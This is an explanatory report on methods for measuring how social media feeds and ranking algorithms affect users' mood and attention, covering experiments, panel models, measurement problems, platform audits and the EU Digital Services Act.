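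During the period Braghieri and colleagues studied, Facebook had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content, so a ranking algorithm can't have caused the harm they found to students' mental health. They think the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers. Part of their evidence is that the effects were larger for groups such as students living off campus, who were more likely to miss social events. If the estimate is right, a platform can harm mental health without recommending anything, so we can't assume that the benefits of leaving today's Facebook come from escaping its algorithm.

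The estimate's accuracy depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that the colleges' scores would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Suppose distress rises from 30 to 36 points at an early college in the year Facebook arrives, and from 20 to 24 at a later college that doesn't have it yet. The difference between the two rises gives an estimated effect of 2 points. But both scores rose by 20%, so if distress tends to grow in proportion to its starting level, Facebook had no effect.

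This is a real concern because Facebook opened first at elite universities and much later at community colleges. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that students at the colleges that got Facebook first already had worse mental health than students at those that got it last, by about as much as the estimated effect. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD, with a margin of error of about ±0.08. Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out these colleges could bias the result downward, since their students seemed more vulnerable and had Facebook for longer. Eckles accepts that this matters for estimating the average effect, but says greater vulnerability is also a reason to doubt that mental health in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without Facebook.

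### Meta's chronological feeds

To study ranking, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change the order of the posts they see. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, working with Meta, which owns both (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). They randomly assigned some consenting users to reverse-chronological feeds and left others on the default algorithm. The chronological group spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. After three months, the two groups did not differ measurably in several political attitudes.

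The result concerns politics, so it doesn't rule out an effect on mood or attention. There is also a dispute about which algorithm the trial tested. According to University College Dublin, Meta made 63 emergency or "break glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the start of November 2020 to make untrustworthy election news less visible. Chhandak Bagchi, who led a reanalysis, realised that these changes, which altered the control group's feed, were made during the experiment.

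Suppose, with invented figures, that untrustworthy sources provide 6% of posts in a chronological feed, 5% in Facebook's ordinary ranked feed and 3% after the emergency changes. If the emergency version ran for half the trial, the ranked feed would average 4%. The algorithm would appear to reduce the share of untrustworthy posts by 2 percentage points, although the ordinary version reduces it by only 1. The emergency changes could have affected the results on attitudes too. If the ordinary algorithm polarised people and the emergency version didn't, a three-month trial that included both might show little effect.

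The random assignment is still valid, so the trial fairly compares chronological feeds with the ranked feeds people had that autumn. The criticism is that readers treated the trial as a judgment of Facebook's algorithm in normal times. The deactivation experiment largely avoided this problem because it ended on 4 November.

The argument has since widened to Meta's role in the research. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who worked on the study, strongly reject the charge that the collaboration let Meta control how researchers coded their variables. Allcott and colleagues, who worked under the same agreement, write that the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and text, and that Meta could not block any result. The critics respond in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original papers explicitly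 mentioned the emergency changes. The critics seem right to want more, because readers need to know what the control group saw, even if academic control over the text protects against censorship.

Even if Meta had changed nothing, the trial would still be limited because participants had been using ranked feeds before it began. The later experiment on X suggests that switching an algorithm off does not necessarily reverse its earlier effects.

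### Why heavier users can be unhappier

Experiments like these are expensive, so most studies compare heavy platform users with lighter ones. As in the research on attention, the heavy users may have differed from the start (self-selection), or low mood may have led them to scroll more (reverse causation).

The table shows three invented people in a quiet week and in a week when each used a feed for 20 more minutes a day.

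| Person | Use in the first week | Mood | Use in the second week | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 minutes a day | 8 | 40 minutes a day | 8 |
| Ben | 60 minutes a day | 6 | 80 minutes a day | 6 |
| Carla | 100 minutes a day | 4 | 120 minutes a day | 4 |

In either week, people whose daily use is 40 minutes higher have moods 2 points lower, so a survey would show a perfect negative correlation between use and mood. But nobody's mood changed when their own use rose. Carla might be lonely, which makes her unhappy and also leaves her with long evenings to fill.

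Researchers who survey the same people repeatedly can do better with a within-person panel model, which compares each person with their own average:

mood now − usual mood = β × (use now − usual use) + other influences

Here β is the change in mood that goes with each extra minute of use. For Ana, Ben and Carla it is 0, which is correct. Subtracting each person's averages removes the influence of anything about them that stays the same, such as temperament or a long-standing lack of friends, even if no one measured it.

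Comparing each user with themselves at different times doesn't remove influences that vary over time, such as an illness that keeps someone in bed for a week, raising their use and lowering their mood. Surveying people more often doesn't solve this, because the illness will still coincide with the heavier use.

A more serious weakness of the within-person model is that it can miss baseline shifts. Suppose years of heavy use lowered Carla's usual mood from 6 to 4 before the study began, and her use has stayed about the same since. Her average mood during the study already includes the two-point fall, so subtracting that average removes the fall from the analysis. The model could correctly show that an unusually heavy week makes no difference to Carla's mood and still miss the damage from her usual heavy use.

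Allcott and colleagues checked non-experimental methods against a randomised experiment. Using their own data as if there had been no experiment, they estimated the effects of Facebook and Instagram on mood with comparisons between people and with within-person models. The errors in both went in unpredictable directions, and some estimates had the wrong sign. Researchers therefore cannot correct such estimates by assuming that they always exaggerate the harm.

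Online tracking can measure how much people use each platform without relying on their memory, but it can't show what they would have believed with a different feed. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) paired two large panel surveys with this kind of tracking and separated differences between people from changes within them. The study found no significant link between social media use and a decline in the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

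### Accounts that copy a user's history

Even with a complete record of what someone watched, researchers can't tell from the record alone how much of it that person would have found without recommendations. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied this problem on YouTube using "counterfactual bots", automated accounts that first copy a real user's viewing history and then behave differently from that user.

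Suppose a volunteer has watched 250 videos. Researchers create two accounts and have both play the first 200, so that YouTube has the same viewing history for each. One account then plays the volunteer's last 50 videos, while the other plays 50 videos by following YouTube's top recommendation each time. If the volunteer's last 50 included 20 hostile political videos and the second account's 50 included only 8, the volunteer went beyond what the top recommendations offered, perhaps through searches, subscriptions or links from other sites. If the second account's 50 included 30, the recommendations were leading toward more hostile videos than the volunteer chose.

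These accounts start from a real person's history, unlike the scripted TikTok accounts described earlier, which had invented interests. A recommender may treat an account with years of varied viewing quite differently from a new one that follows a simple script.

Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation*, from the University of Pennsylvania, summarises research by Hosseinmardi and Duncan Watts as showing that user choice and audience demand drive most viewing of extreme content. It also cites a study in which only 0.4% of recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. At that rate, someone who saw 500 recommendations a week would still get two such videos. But the findings are good evidence against the popular view that algorithms draw uninterested people toward extremes.

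These comparisons are less useful for showing whether an algorithm changed someone's tastes in the first place. Suppose two years of recommendations had given the volunteer an appetite for angry videos. The automated account would copy that influence along with the first 200 videos, and the comparison would treat it as the volunteer's own choice. Researchers could start the comparison earlier, when a person first joins, but an automated account can't stand in for the person for two years. It also has no mood, so the method can measure what a system recommends but not how the recommendations affect anyone.

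### Creators and friends

In most experiments so far, researchers assign feeds to individuals and assume that one person's feed doesn't affect anyone else. On a social network it often does, a problem called interference.

Suppose Dev is in the treatment group, and a calmer feed makes Dev write fewer angry replies. Dev's friend Ella is in the control group, but she sees fewer angry replies too, so her mood also improves. The gap between the groups shrinks, and the trial underestimates the benefit. In deactivation experiments, the bias may come from participants quitting alone. Someone who quits Facebook alone can miss invitations that their friends still post there, while friends who all quit together would have to invite each other some other way.

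Braghieri and colleagues say an advantage of their college study is that it captures users' effects on one another, because almost a whole community got Facebook at once. Their estimate is about 40% larger than the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020. Users' effects on one another could explain the gap, but so could the younger sample, the different questionnaire or the changes to Facebook over 16 years.

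A trial's results may also differ from the effects of changing the whole platform because creators respond to ranking. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn what to post from which messages are rewarded by ranking, and that over time this changes the supply of posts available to everyone. The argument concerns misinformation, but it would apply equally to angry posts or to videos with a shock in the first second.

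A trial on a small share of users can miss the effects of creators adapting to a new ranking. In a hypothetical example, a platform tests a ranking on 1% of users, and the share of angry posts in their feeds falls from 10% to 8%. Creators hardly notice. If the platform then adopts the ranking for everyone, creators who specialise in angry posts lose about a fifth of their views. Some change their style, and a year later the share is 5%. The trial correctly measured the 2-point fall from reordering existing posts, but this was less than half of the eventual 5-point fall.

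The same reasoning applies to Meta's chronological feeds. The algorithm no longer ranked posts for people given these feeds, but they were still reading posts by people who had spent years learning what it promoted. Clementson therefore sees no contradiction between mixed findings on short-term persuasion and serious risks to what circulates online.

This account plausibly explains why individual trials might understate the effect of ranking, but not by how much. Stray and colleagues similarly predict that their rankers would reduce hostility more if a platform adopted them, because of network effects and creators' incentives. Elections and wars also change what people post, so a rise in angry posts after a change in ranking would not by itself show that creators were responding to the algorithm.

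The wider effect on mood could even be the opposite of the trial's. Hiding toxic posts seems to have made people lonelier, perhaps because it also hid news of their friends. If a platform instead gave people less reason to be rude, a cousin might still post about the football match but leave out the insults, so users would see less toxicity and still hear from people they know.

### Assigning whole regions or groups of friends

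Researchers can address interference by giving everyone in a region or group of friends the same feed and comparing groups instead of individuals. If Dev and Ella both get the calmer feed, the result includes the effect of Dev's gentler replies on Ella.

The cost is precision. People in one town share the same weather, news and employers, so surveying 100 of them provides less information than surveying 100 people from different places. The usual correction is:

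effective number of people = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of people in each group, and r is the share of the variation in mood that lies between groups. The table uses an assumed r of 0.02 and 20,000 participants, with half getting each feed.

| How researchers assign the feeds | Effective number of people | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
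| Person by person | 20,000 | 0.04 SD |
| 200 groups of 100 friends | About 6,700 | 0.07 SD |
| 20 regions of 1,000 people | About 950 | 0.18 SD |

Surveying ten times as many people in the same 20 regions would hardly help, because the effective sample size would rise only to about 1,000. Adding more regions would help much more, as would adjusting for how each region's mood was changing before the trial.

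A trial that changes the feed for groups of friends is cheaper, but it captures only the effects friends have on each other. A creator with a million followers won't change style because a few hundred of them have a new feed. To give creators a reason to adapt, a trial has to cover most of their audience, which is easier in a country with its own language than in one American state. Even there, creators with audiences abroad would respond partly to the old ranking.

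Researchers could measure interference directly by varying how many people in each region get the new feed, say 10% in some regions and 90% in others. If people still on the old feed see calmer posts in the 90% regions but not in the 10% regions, the change must have reached them through what others post. The trial would have to run long enough for creators to notice which posts no longer do well and try something else, and nobody knows how many months that takes.

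## Measuring attention and mood repeatedly over months

Random assignment of people or whole regions makes groups comparable at the start of a trial, but six months later a mood rating of "7 out of 10" may mean different things to each group. Most mood questionnaires ask people to judge themselves by their own standard, and a feed that shifts people's reference points could shift that standard too.

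### When the rating scale moves

Suppose Maya rates her mood 7 out of 10 in January. Over the next six months, her feed lowers her mood to what she would have called a 6 in January. But she has got used to feeling flat and thinks of it as a fairly good mood, so she answers 7 again and her rating doesn't show the drop. Someone else who spends six months looking at other people's holidays might rate an unchanged mood lower because their idea of a 10 has risen.

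Researchers who study patients' quality of life call this response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, say it occurs whenever change in the thing being measured doesn't fully explain the change in people's scores. They trace the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves more dogmatic afterwards, although interviews suggested that the programme had helped. Howard argued that their internal standard for dogmatism had changed.

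Recalibration is a change in the standard a person uses to rate something. Vanier and colleagues give the example of someone who rates their back pain 5 out of 10, then has a kidney stone and rates the same back pain 3. People can also change how much weight they give to parts of their lives, such as friends or health, or what they think a good life includes.

A control group doesn't solve the problem if the feed changes people's standards, because the change then occurs mainly in one group. In a trial comparing 1,000 people like Maya with 1,000 people whose mood and standards stayed the same, both groups would average 7 and the trial would show no effect.

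In *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 150 studies and found typical recalibration effects of 0.20 to 0.30 SD. A serious illness probably changes people's standards more than a feed does. But ranking changes usually have such small effects on well-being that a recalibration a fifth as large as those in the review could hide them completely.

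Some changes in how people rate the same experience reflect real changes in how it feels. Quiet evenings may really feel worse to Maya (a baseline shift), or she may only have started using the numbers differently (a response shift). Stevens's objection to Helson raised the same question, and we can't tell which has happened from the rating alone.

### Checking whether the standard has moved

One remedy is to ask people in June to rate again how they felt in January, which researchers call a then-test. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* describes a patient who rated his pain 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thought the 8 should have been a 6, so his improvement shrank from three points to one. If Maya re-rated her January mood in June as an 8, comparing that with her current 7 would reveal the fall.

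The then-test is weak because it relies on memory. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, warn that people may infer how they used to feel from how they feel now and their assumptions about how they have changed. This is a serious risk in research on feeds, because someone who has read that TikTok makes people miserable may wrongly remember being happier before they joined.

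Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of fictional people, which participants rate on the same scale each time, so they don't have to remember their past moods. If Maya gives a fictional neighbour 6 in January and 7 in June, her standard has probably moved by about a point. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* says the method assumes that everyone understands the description in the same way and that people judge themselves by the standard they apply to the character. The second assumption would fail if Maya were stricter with herself than with her neighbour.

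Vignettes also produce noisy data. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* (Topp, Heesen and colleagues, 2020), 100 patients rated 16 vignettes, and 93 of them rated the same vignettes again three to six months later. The average rating did not change significantly for 13 of the vignettes, but individuals' ratings varied so much that agreement between the two occasions never exceeded 0.55, where 1 would be perfect. Topp and colleagues doubt that vignettes are suitable for detecting response shift. Vignettes might still work in a large trial, where random changes would mostly average out, but researchers couldn't rely on them to correct one person's rating.

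Tests of measurement invariance check the questionnaire answers themselves for response shift. Suppose people's answers about cheerfulness, calm, energy, sleep and interest in things normally rise and fall together. If four of them fall by half a point and cheerfulness doesn't, people may have changed what they mean by "cheerful". But a feed full of comedy might also have kept them cheerful while they became more tired. Sébille and colleagues add that these tests assume only a minority of the questions have shifted. If Maya's whole idea of a good day had changed, all five answers could shift together and the test would miss the change.

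Fixed behavioural tasks, such as the timed reading of equally slow chapters, avoid rating scales. But they measure what people do, so they can't replace questions about how people feel, and participants may keep reading just to please the researchers. Sébille and colleagues conclude that no single method is best. Combining ratings with a behavioural task seems safest, because a change in what someone counts as a 7 shouldn't affect how long they read.

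### Screen time from memory and from logs

Researchers also need to know how much people use a feed, and people are poor at estimating this. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 66 comparisons between self-reported and logged use of phones, social media and other digital media. The correlation was 0.38, so people's estimates account for only about 14% of the variation in their logged use. Scales of problematic use correlated even more weakly with logged use, at 0.25.

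There is no simple correction for these errors. In 49 comparisons of averages, the self-reported figure was within 5% of the logged one only three times, too high 23 times and too low 23 times. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) cites a more recent study by Goetzen and colleagues (2023), which found that TikTok users tend to overestimate their time on the app.

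Errors in people's estimates of their use can also create false links between use and mood. Parry and colleagues cite a study in which the accuracy of these estimates was related to well-being. If two people each use a feed for two hours a day, but the unhappy one guesses three hours and the happy one guesses two, a survey would suggest that unhappy people use the feed more.

Device logs are better, but they can count an app running in the background as active use, and a log from one phone misses what the same person does on a tablet. People may also use their phones differently because they know someone is recording them.

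### Why a strong effect can come with an unreliable test

In the Stroop test, almost everyone is slower to name the colour a word is printed in when the word names a different colour. Psychologists can reproduce this effect easily, but the same people can get quite different scores when they take the test again, so it may be a poor way to track a person's attention over months.

In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) gave two groups of about 50 to 60 students several such tests twice, three weeks apart. Reliability here means how consistently a test separates one person from another, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

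| Test | What people do | Reliability, first group | Reliability, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanker | Report an arrow's direction and ignore the arrows around it | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Stroop | Name a word's colour and ignore its meaning | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Stop-signal | Cancel a response when a tone sounds | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Go/no-go | Press a key for most letters but not for one of them | 0.76 | 0.76 |

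(The flanker and Stroop figures are for reaction times, and the go/no-go figure is for wrongly pressing the key.)

Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains the apparent contradiction with a formula:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance from measurement error)

Suppose conflicting colour words slow people by 80 milliseconds on average. If the true slowing has an SD of 15 milliseconds between people and measurement error has an SD of 20, the reliability is 225 / (225 + 400), or 0.36. With 100 people, the average would typically be within about 2.5 milliseconds of the true figure, so the effect would be clearly detectable. But if one person scored 70 in January and 95 in June, the change could easily be measurement error. The similarity between people that helps make the average effect easy to detect also makes it hard to tell individuals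 apart.

Many of these scores are also differences between two conditions. In Hedge's first group, flanker reaction times had reliabilities of 0.74 when the arrows matched and 0.66 when they conflicted, but the difference in reaction time had a reliability of only 0.40. Subtracting removes most of the variation in people's general speed but leaves the measurement error from both conditions.

A trial can still use an unreliable test to compare group averages, but it needs more people. If the reliability is 0.5, a change of 0.2 SD in people's true scores will look like 0.14 SD, and detecting it will take about twice as many people as with a perfectly reliable test. The second Douyin experiment, which used a Stroop test, could therefore show an average change in attention but would be much less informative about which users had changed.

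Better tests may help. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports versions of the flanker and Stroop tests that gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials each. *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations* found that a smartphone go/no-go test tracked changes within the same person from one occasion to the next moderately well, while a Stroop test did not.

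### Practice

People get better at tests they take repeatedly. In *Plateau of practice effects and noise with repeat SDMT testing*, Novakova, Rosenstein and colleagues (2025) studied 71 people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that can impair thinking, who took a monthly test of matching symbols to numbers. Scores rose by an average of 0.54 points per test until about the eighteenth, for a total gain of roughly 9 points, or 0.7 SD.

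Most of the gain may have come from learning the test itself. Novakova and colleagues cite a similar study in which patients improved for two years, then fell back to their starting level when researchers changed which symbol went with which number. Scores on other tests level off sooner. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* cites a meta-analysis in which scores on a wide range of ability tests stopped rising after about the third attempt.

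Using new questions each time reduces practice effects. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, scores on a retaken test rise on average by about 0.4 SD with identical questions and 0.2 SD with alternative versions. In *Feasibility of Digital Memory Assessments in an Unsupervised and Remote Study Setting*, people took memory tests every week for up to 12 weeks without seeing any item twice, and their scores showed little or no practice effect.

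Without a control group, practice on the test could hide a decline in attention. If a person's attention fell by 0.2 SD while practice added 0.4 SD, their score would rise by 0.2 SD. With a control group, practice cancels out only if both groups get the same amount. If people with a livelier feed find the test duller and skip more sessions, they will get less practice, and their lower scores could be mistaken for damage from the feed.

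### Monthly surveys, daily prompts and questions in the feed

In a monthly survey, researchers can ask people how they have felt over the past two weeks. This interrupts people very little, so it probably influences their behaviour least. But the answers depend on memory, and a bad morning may make the whole fortnight seem worse.

In experience sampling, a phone prompts people several times a day to report how they feel at that moment. *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood* describes a set of 11 short statements for this, including "I feel cheerful", "I feel lonely" and "I can concentrate well". A baseline shift should affect more than the time people spend scrolling, and prompts can also reach them at work or at dinner. Five prompts a day for one week each month would give up to 35 readings a month, enough to show both a person's average mood and how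 much it varies.

The prompts may change the people who answer them. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* explains that repeated questions draw attention to feelings, and that people who anticipate the next prompt may change what they do before it arrives. The study found that emotional clarity, or how well people understand their own feelings, increased over time regardless of how often they received prompts, so sending fewer prompts may not reduce this effect. A prompt also makes people pick up their phones, and they may then open TikTok.

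Researchers can also place questions in the feed itself. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment on X that did this. Participants rated two emotions from 0 to 100 in coloured boxes among the posts, answering about 13 or 14 times on average. Those who saw more hostile political posts rated their anger 5.1 points higher than the control group did, and their sadness 4.4 points higher. Neither difference was significant in a survey after the experiment, which asked about emotions while reading social media over the previous week.

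The researchers think the feelings were probably short-lived. But the final survey was less sensitive, because it used a five-point scale and relied on memory, so it could have missed a small lasting effect. Daily prompts outside X would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

Questions in the feed interrupt scrolling and may make people notice that they are angry. Piccardi and colleagues showed the control group questions at the same rate and in equivalent positions, so the interruption alone shouldn't create a difference between the groups. People's real feeds also have an advantage over imitation platforms, where participants may behave less naturally because they know they are in a study (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, 2024).

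People see a question in the feed only when they are using the feed, which can bias a long trial. Suppose someone's mood is usually 7 when they scroll at lunchtime and 5 when they scroll late at night. If a new feed leads them to stop scrolling late at night, their average answer rises from 6 to 7, even if their mood at each time of day has not changed.

### Inferring emotion from posts and clicks

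A text classifier, which is software that sorts posts into categories, can label millions of existing posts as angry or cheerful. This is faster and cheaper than asking people how they feel, but the emotion expressed in a post may differ from what its readers feel. For example, a post celebrating a last-minute goal is cheerful, but it may upset readers who support the other team.

Researchers usually check such a classifier against people who label the same posts. In the X experiment, the language model agreed with trained annotators about hostile political content roughly as well as they agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the model recognised what the posts expressed, but it doesn't show how reading them made people feel, so the researchers asked participants about that separately.

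Engagement data have a similar limitation. In that experiment, people's anger and sadness changed, but how often they liked or reposted posts and how long they spent on X did not change significantly. A platform that looked only for significant changes in these measures would have missed the emotional effect. The experiment was too small to rule out a change in engagement, since the repost rate was 1.07% among people who saw more hostile posts and 0.52% in their control group. Even a clear rise in reposts would be ambiguous, because people share posts that delight them as well as posts that enrage them.

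Usage records are also a limited guide to who feels addicted. Yang and colleagues compared survey answers with TikTok records donated by 107 users. Users whose answers suggested addiction watched for longer and returned more often during the day, but a model using such records identified these users only moderately well. Two people can both watch for three hours a day even if one is content and the other wishes they could stop.

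The table gives a workable set of measurements for a study lasting several months. The suggested frequencies balance precision against the burden on participants.

| Outcome | Instrument | Frequency | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mood | Questionnaire with anchoring vignettes | Monthly | Response shift |
| Mood during the day | Short phone prompts | Five a day, one week a month | Prompts changing how people feel or behave |
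| Reaction to posts | Single questions in the feed | A few a week | No answers when people are not scrolling |
| Sustained attention | Go/no-go test with new items | Monthly, after practice sessions | Practice and effort |
| Patience with slow activities | Minutes spent reading a new chapter | Every three months | Some chapters being more interesting than others |
| Time on the feed | Device logs | Continuous | Background activity and other devices |
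| Emotional tone of the feed | Text classifier | Continuous | Readers reacting differently to the same post |

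## What auditors can observe and what the law lets them demand

Anyone can survey volunteers about their mood. To link the answers to a feed, an auditor also has to find out what the feed showed each person and, ideally, change it for some of them. The platform controls the feed and keeps the fullest records, so an outside auditor has to simulate users, recruit real ones or use the law to get data from the company.

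### Five ways to study a feed

| Method | What goes in | What the auditor sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | Automated accounts that follow a script | What the system recommends in response | Any change in a person |
| Data donation | Activity records that users export and share | What real users watched, and when | How they felt, and why the system chose those videos |
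| Browser extension | Software that users install on a computer | The feed as it appeared, which the extension can also alter | Anything people do in phone apps |
| Phone screen capture | Screenshots every few seconds | Whatever was on the screen, in every app | How the person felt, and how the system ranked posts |
| Platform experiment | Different feeds for randomly chosen users | The effect on whatever the company measures | Everything it doesn't measure and, for outsiders, usually the results |

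The trials that reordered or hid posts relied on browser extensions, so they could not reach phone apps, but screen capture can record what happens in them. The Screenomics project at Stanford University takes a screenshot every five seconds while a phone is in use. Three hours of use would produce 2,160 images, enough to show that someone went from a run of sad videos on TikTok to a long exchange with a friend. The images would also include the friend's messages and the person's bank balance, so people who agree to take part may be unusual.

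### A YouTube audit with angry accounts

In *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, Habib and Nithyanand (2025) created 560 sock puppets and gave most of them a fixed preference. Each account began with one video about news, fitness or gaming, or one chosen at random. YouTube then offered a list of 20 videos to watch next. An account that preferred anger picked the video with the most angry language in its transcript, and repeated this about 100 times.

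Other accounts preferred language that expressed grievance, group identity, negative feeling or positive feeling. Control accounts picked videos at random. Another set chose the video whose transcript had the highest proportion of the letter h, to show the effect of a meaningless preference.

The table shows how much more angry language YouTube recommended to accounts that looked for it than to control accounts, and how many more h's it recommended to accounts that looked for those. The SDs here measure the spread between videos. The last column compares the anger in an account's recommendations with the anger in what YouTube recommended to a signed-out visitor watching the same videos.

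| First video | More anger | More of the letter h | Anger when signed in, compared with signed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 138% (0.73 SD) | 32% (0.34 SD) | 8% lower |
| Fitness | 271% (1.11 SD) | 27% (0.29 SD) | 6% lower |
| Gaming | 116% (0.80 SD) | 25% (0.26 SD) | 9% lower |
| Random | 90% (0.48 SD) | 20% (0.48 SD) | 8% lower |

Accounts that chose angry videos clearly got more of them. If 5 of every 1,000 words in the control accounts' recommendations were angry, a rise of 138% would bring this to about 12. Results for positive language were weaker, with increases of 4% to 49%.

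The result for the letter h is a reason for some caution about the size of the effect. YouTube has no obvious reason to track anyone's fondness for a letter, yet among accounts that started from random videos, the increase for h was as large in SDs as the increase for anger. This was the only statistically significant increase for h. Recommended videos tend to resemble the video beside them, so selecting for almost any feature may produce more of it. With news, fitness and gaming, the effect for anger was two to four times as large, which is better evidence that YouTube's system responds to something about angry content in particular.

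Habib and Nithyanand expected an account's viewing history to add to the reinforcement, but it slightly reduced the anger compared with the signed-out results. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the video someone is watching and what other viewers watched next. History may still matter, because they also report that the reinforcement grew over time and carried over to recommendations beside unrelated videos.

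The accounts skipped videos without English transcripts, and the paper still has a placeholder where the share of such videos should be. Counting words is a crude way to measure anger, because a calm documentary about a riot could score higher than an angry rant about a referee.

Like the scripted TikTok accounts, these accounts had no tastes that could change, so the audit could show YouTube reinforcing their choices but not how the videos might change a person. A real viewer might tire of angry videos, develop a taste for them, or keep watching while feeling worse. Few people would choose the angriest of 20 videos 100 times in a row, so the audit probably also overstates how many angry videos an ordinary viewer would see.

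### Records from real users

In data donation, researchers study a real person's history instead of using a script. Yang and colleagues relied on people's right under European data protection law to get a copy of their own data, so the researchers did not need TikTok's permission.

The researchers first surveyed 1,590 regular TikTok users in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area. They classed 27% as highly likely to be addicted, either because of their answers to six questions about things like withdrawal and relapse or because they agreed that they were addicted. They then invited everyone to donate their records, offering $5 for a viewing history and up to $16 in total. Of the 430 people who signed up, 187 sent data, and 107 of those datasets were usable, about 7% of the number surveyed.

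TikTok provided only the last 180 days of viewing history, so a one-year study would need at least three exports from each person. Yang and colleagues required records from at least 90 different days. The rule gave them enough data on each person but excluded anyone who seldom used the app. In a study of gradual harm, a similar rule would leave out someone who felt worse each month and then deleted TikTok.

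Even with a complete viewing history, an auditor can't tell a change in the person from a change in the recommendations. Adding regular mood surveys would show whether the person's mood fell as sad videos became more common, and which change came first, but not what caused the fall in mood.

### Experiments inside the platforms

Platforms can change the feeds of millions of randomly chosen users and keep them different for years, which outside auditors can't do. They often do this with a holdout group, a random set of users who don't get a new feature, to measure the feature's effect. Outsiders usually learn about these experiments only if the company publishes them or they come out in a court case.

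*Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) describes an experiment that came to light through a confidential company document from 2023. TikTok had developed a safeguard to break up long runs of similar, potentially harmful videos. It left the safeguard off for 10% of its American users (about 15 million people), partly to measure the effect on daily active users. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who entered the control group on 25 January 2022 and died by suicide within a month.

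TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he viewed in the last two weeks of his life. According to a letter from two senators, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and nearly 10% broke TikTok's rules. The review shows how completely a platform can reconstruct what one person saw, though it can't establish whether the safeguard would have prevented his death.

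The experiment could also have shown whether the safeguard improved people's mood. With millions of people in each group, a survey could have detected even a very small difference, but the published accounts don't mention one. The senators asked TikTok for every measure it had used and for the full results, including differences between the groups, by 1 September 2026. They accepted that companies commonly test whether features work, but objected that TikTok seemed preoccupied with engagement and had included minors in the experiment.

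### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets regulators demand such evidence. Its strictest rules apply to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Part of the law | What a very large platform must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to mental well-being | In force, with preliminary findings against TikTok, Instagram and Facebook |
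| Article 37 | Pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year | In force, and companies publish the reports |
| Article 38 | Offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling | In force |
| Article 40 | Give data to approved researchers who study systemic risks | Open to applications since October 2025, but nobody had received data by 20 May 2026 |

The European Commission, which enforces these rules, has made three preliminary findings about recommender systems this year. The first, on 6 February, covered TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) reports that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok called the findings "categorically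 false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

In July the Commission reached a similar conclusion about Instagram and Facebook, as Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports. Personalised recommendations were again among the features it criticised.

The third finding, on 6 November, concerned the ranking of TikTok's For You feed. The Commission objected to "rabbit holes", in which watching videos about sadness, isolation or body image leads to more and more of them. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, Martin (2026) reports that investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. The investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither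 the law nor TikTok's rules. An official said they had not needed access to the exact algorithm.

The Commission also found that TikTok's remedies don't work well, because refreshing the feed helps only briefly and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. This partly matches the earlier audit with automated accounts. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual global revenue.

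This is probably good evidence about what TikTok recommends, although outsiders can't check it because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret. The evidence about harm seems to rest on existing research and expert judgement. None of the published descriptions mentions a test of whether individual users' mood or attention changed over months. The law does not require such a test, since Article 34 covers foreseeable as well as actual harm.

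### What the yearly audits check

Under Article 37, independent auditors assess whether a company has met its legal obligations. They can do much of this by checking documents and testing systems, without surveying users. No published audit appears to have followed users' mood, attention or expectations over time.

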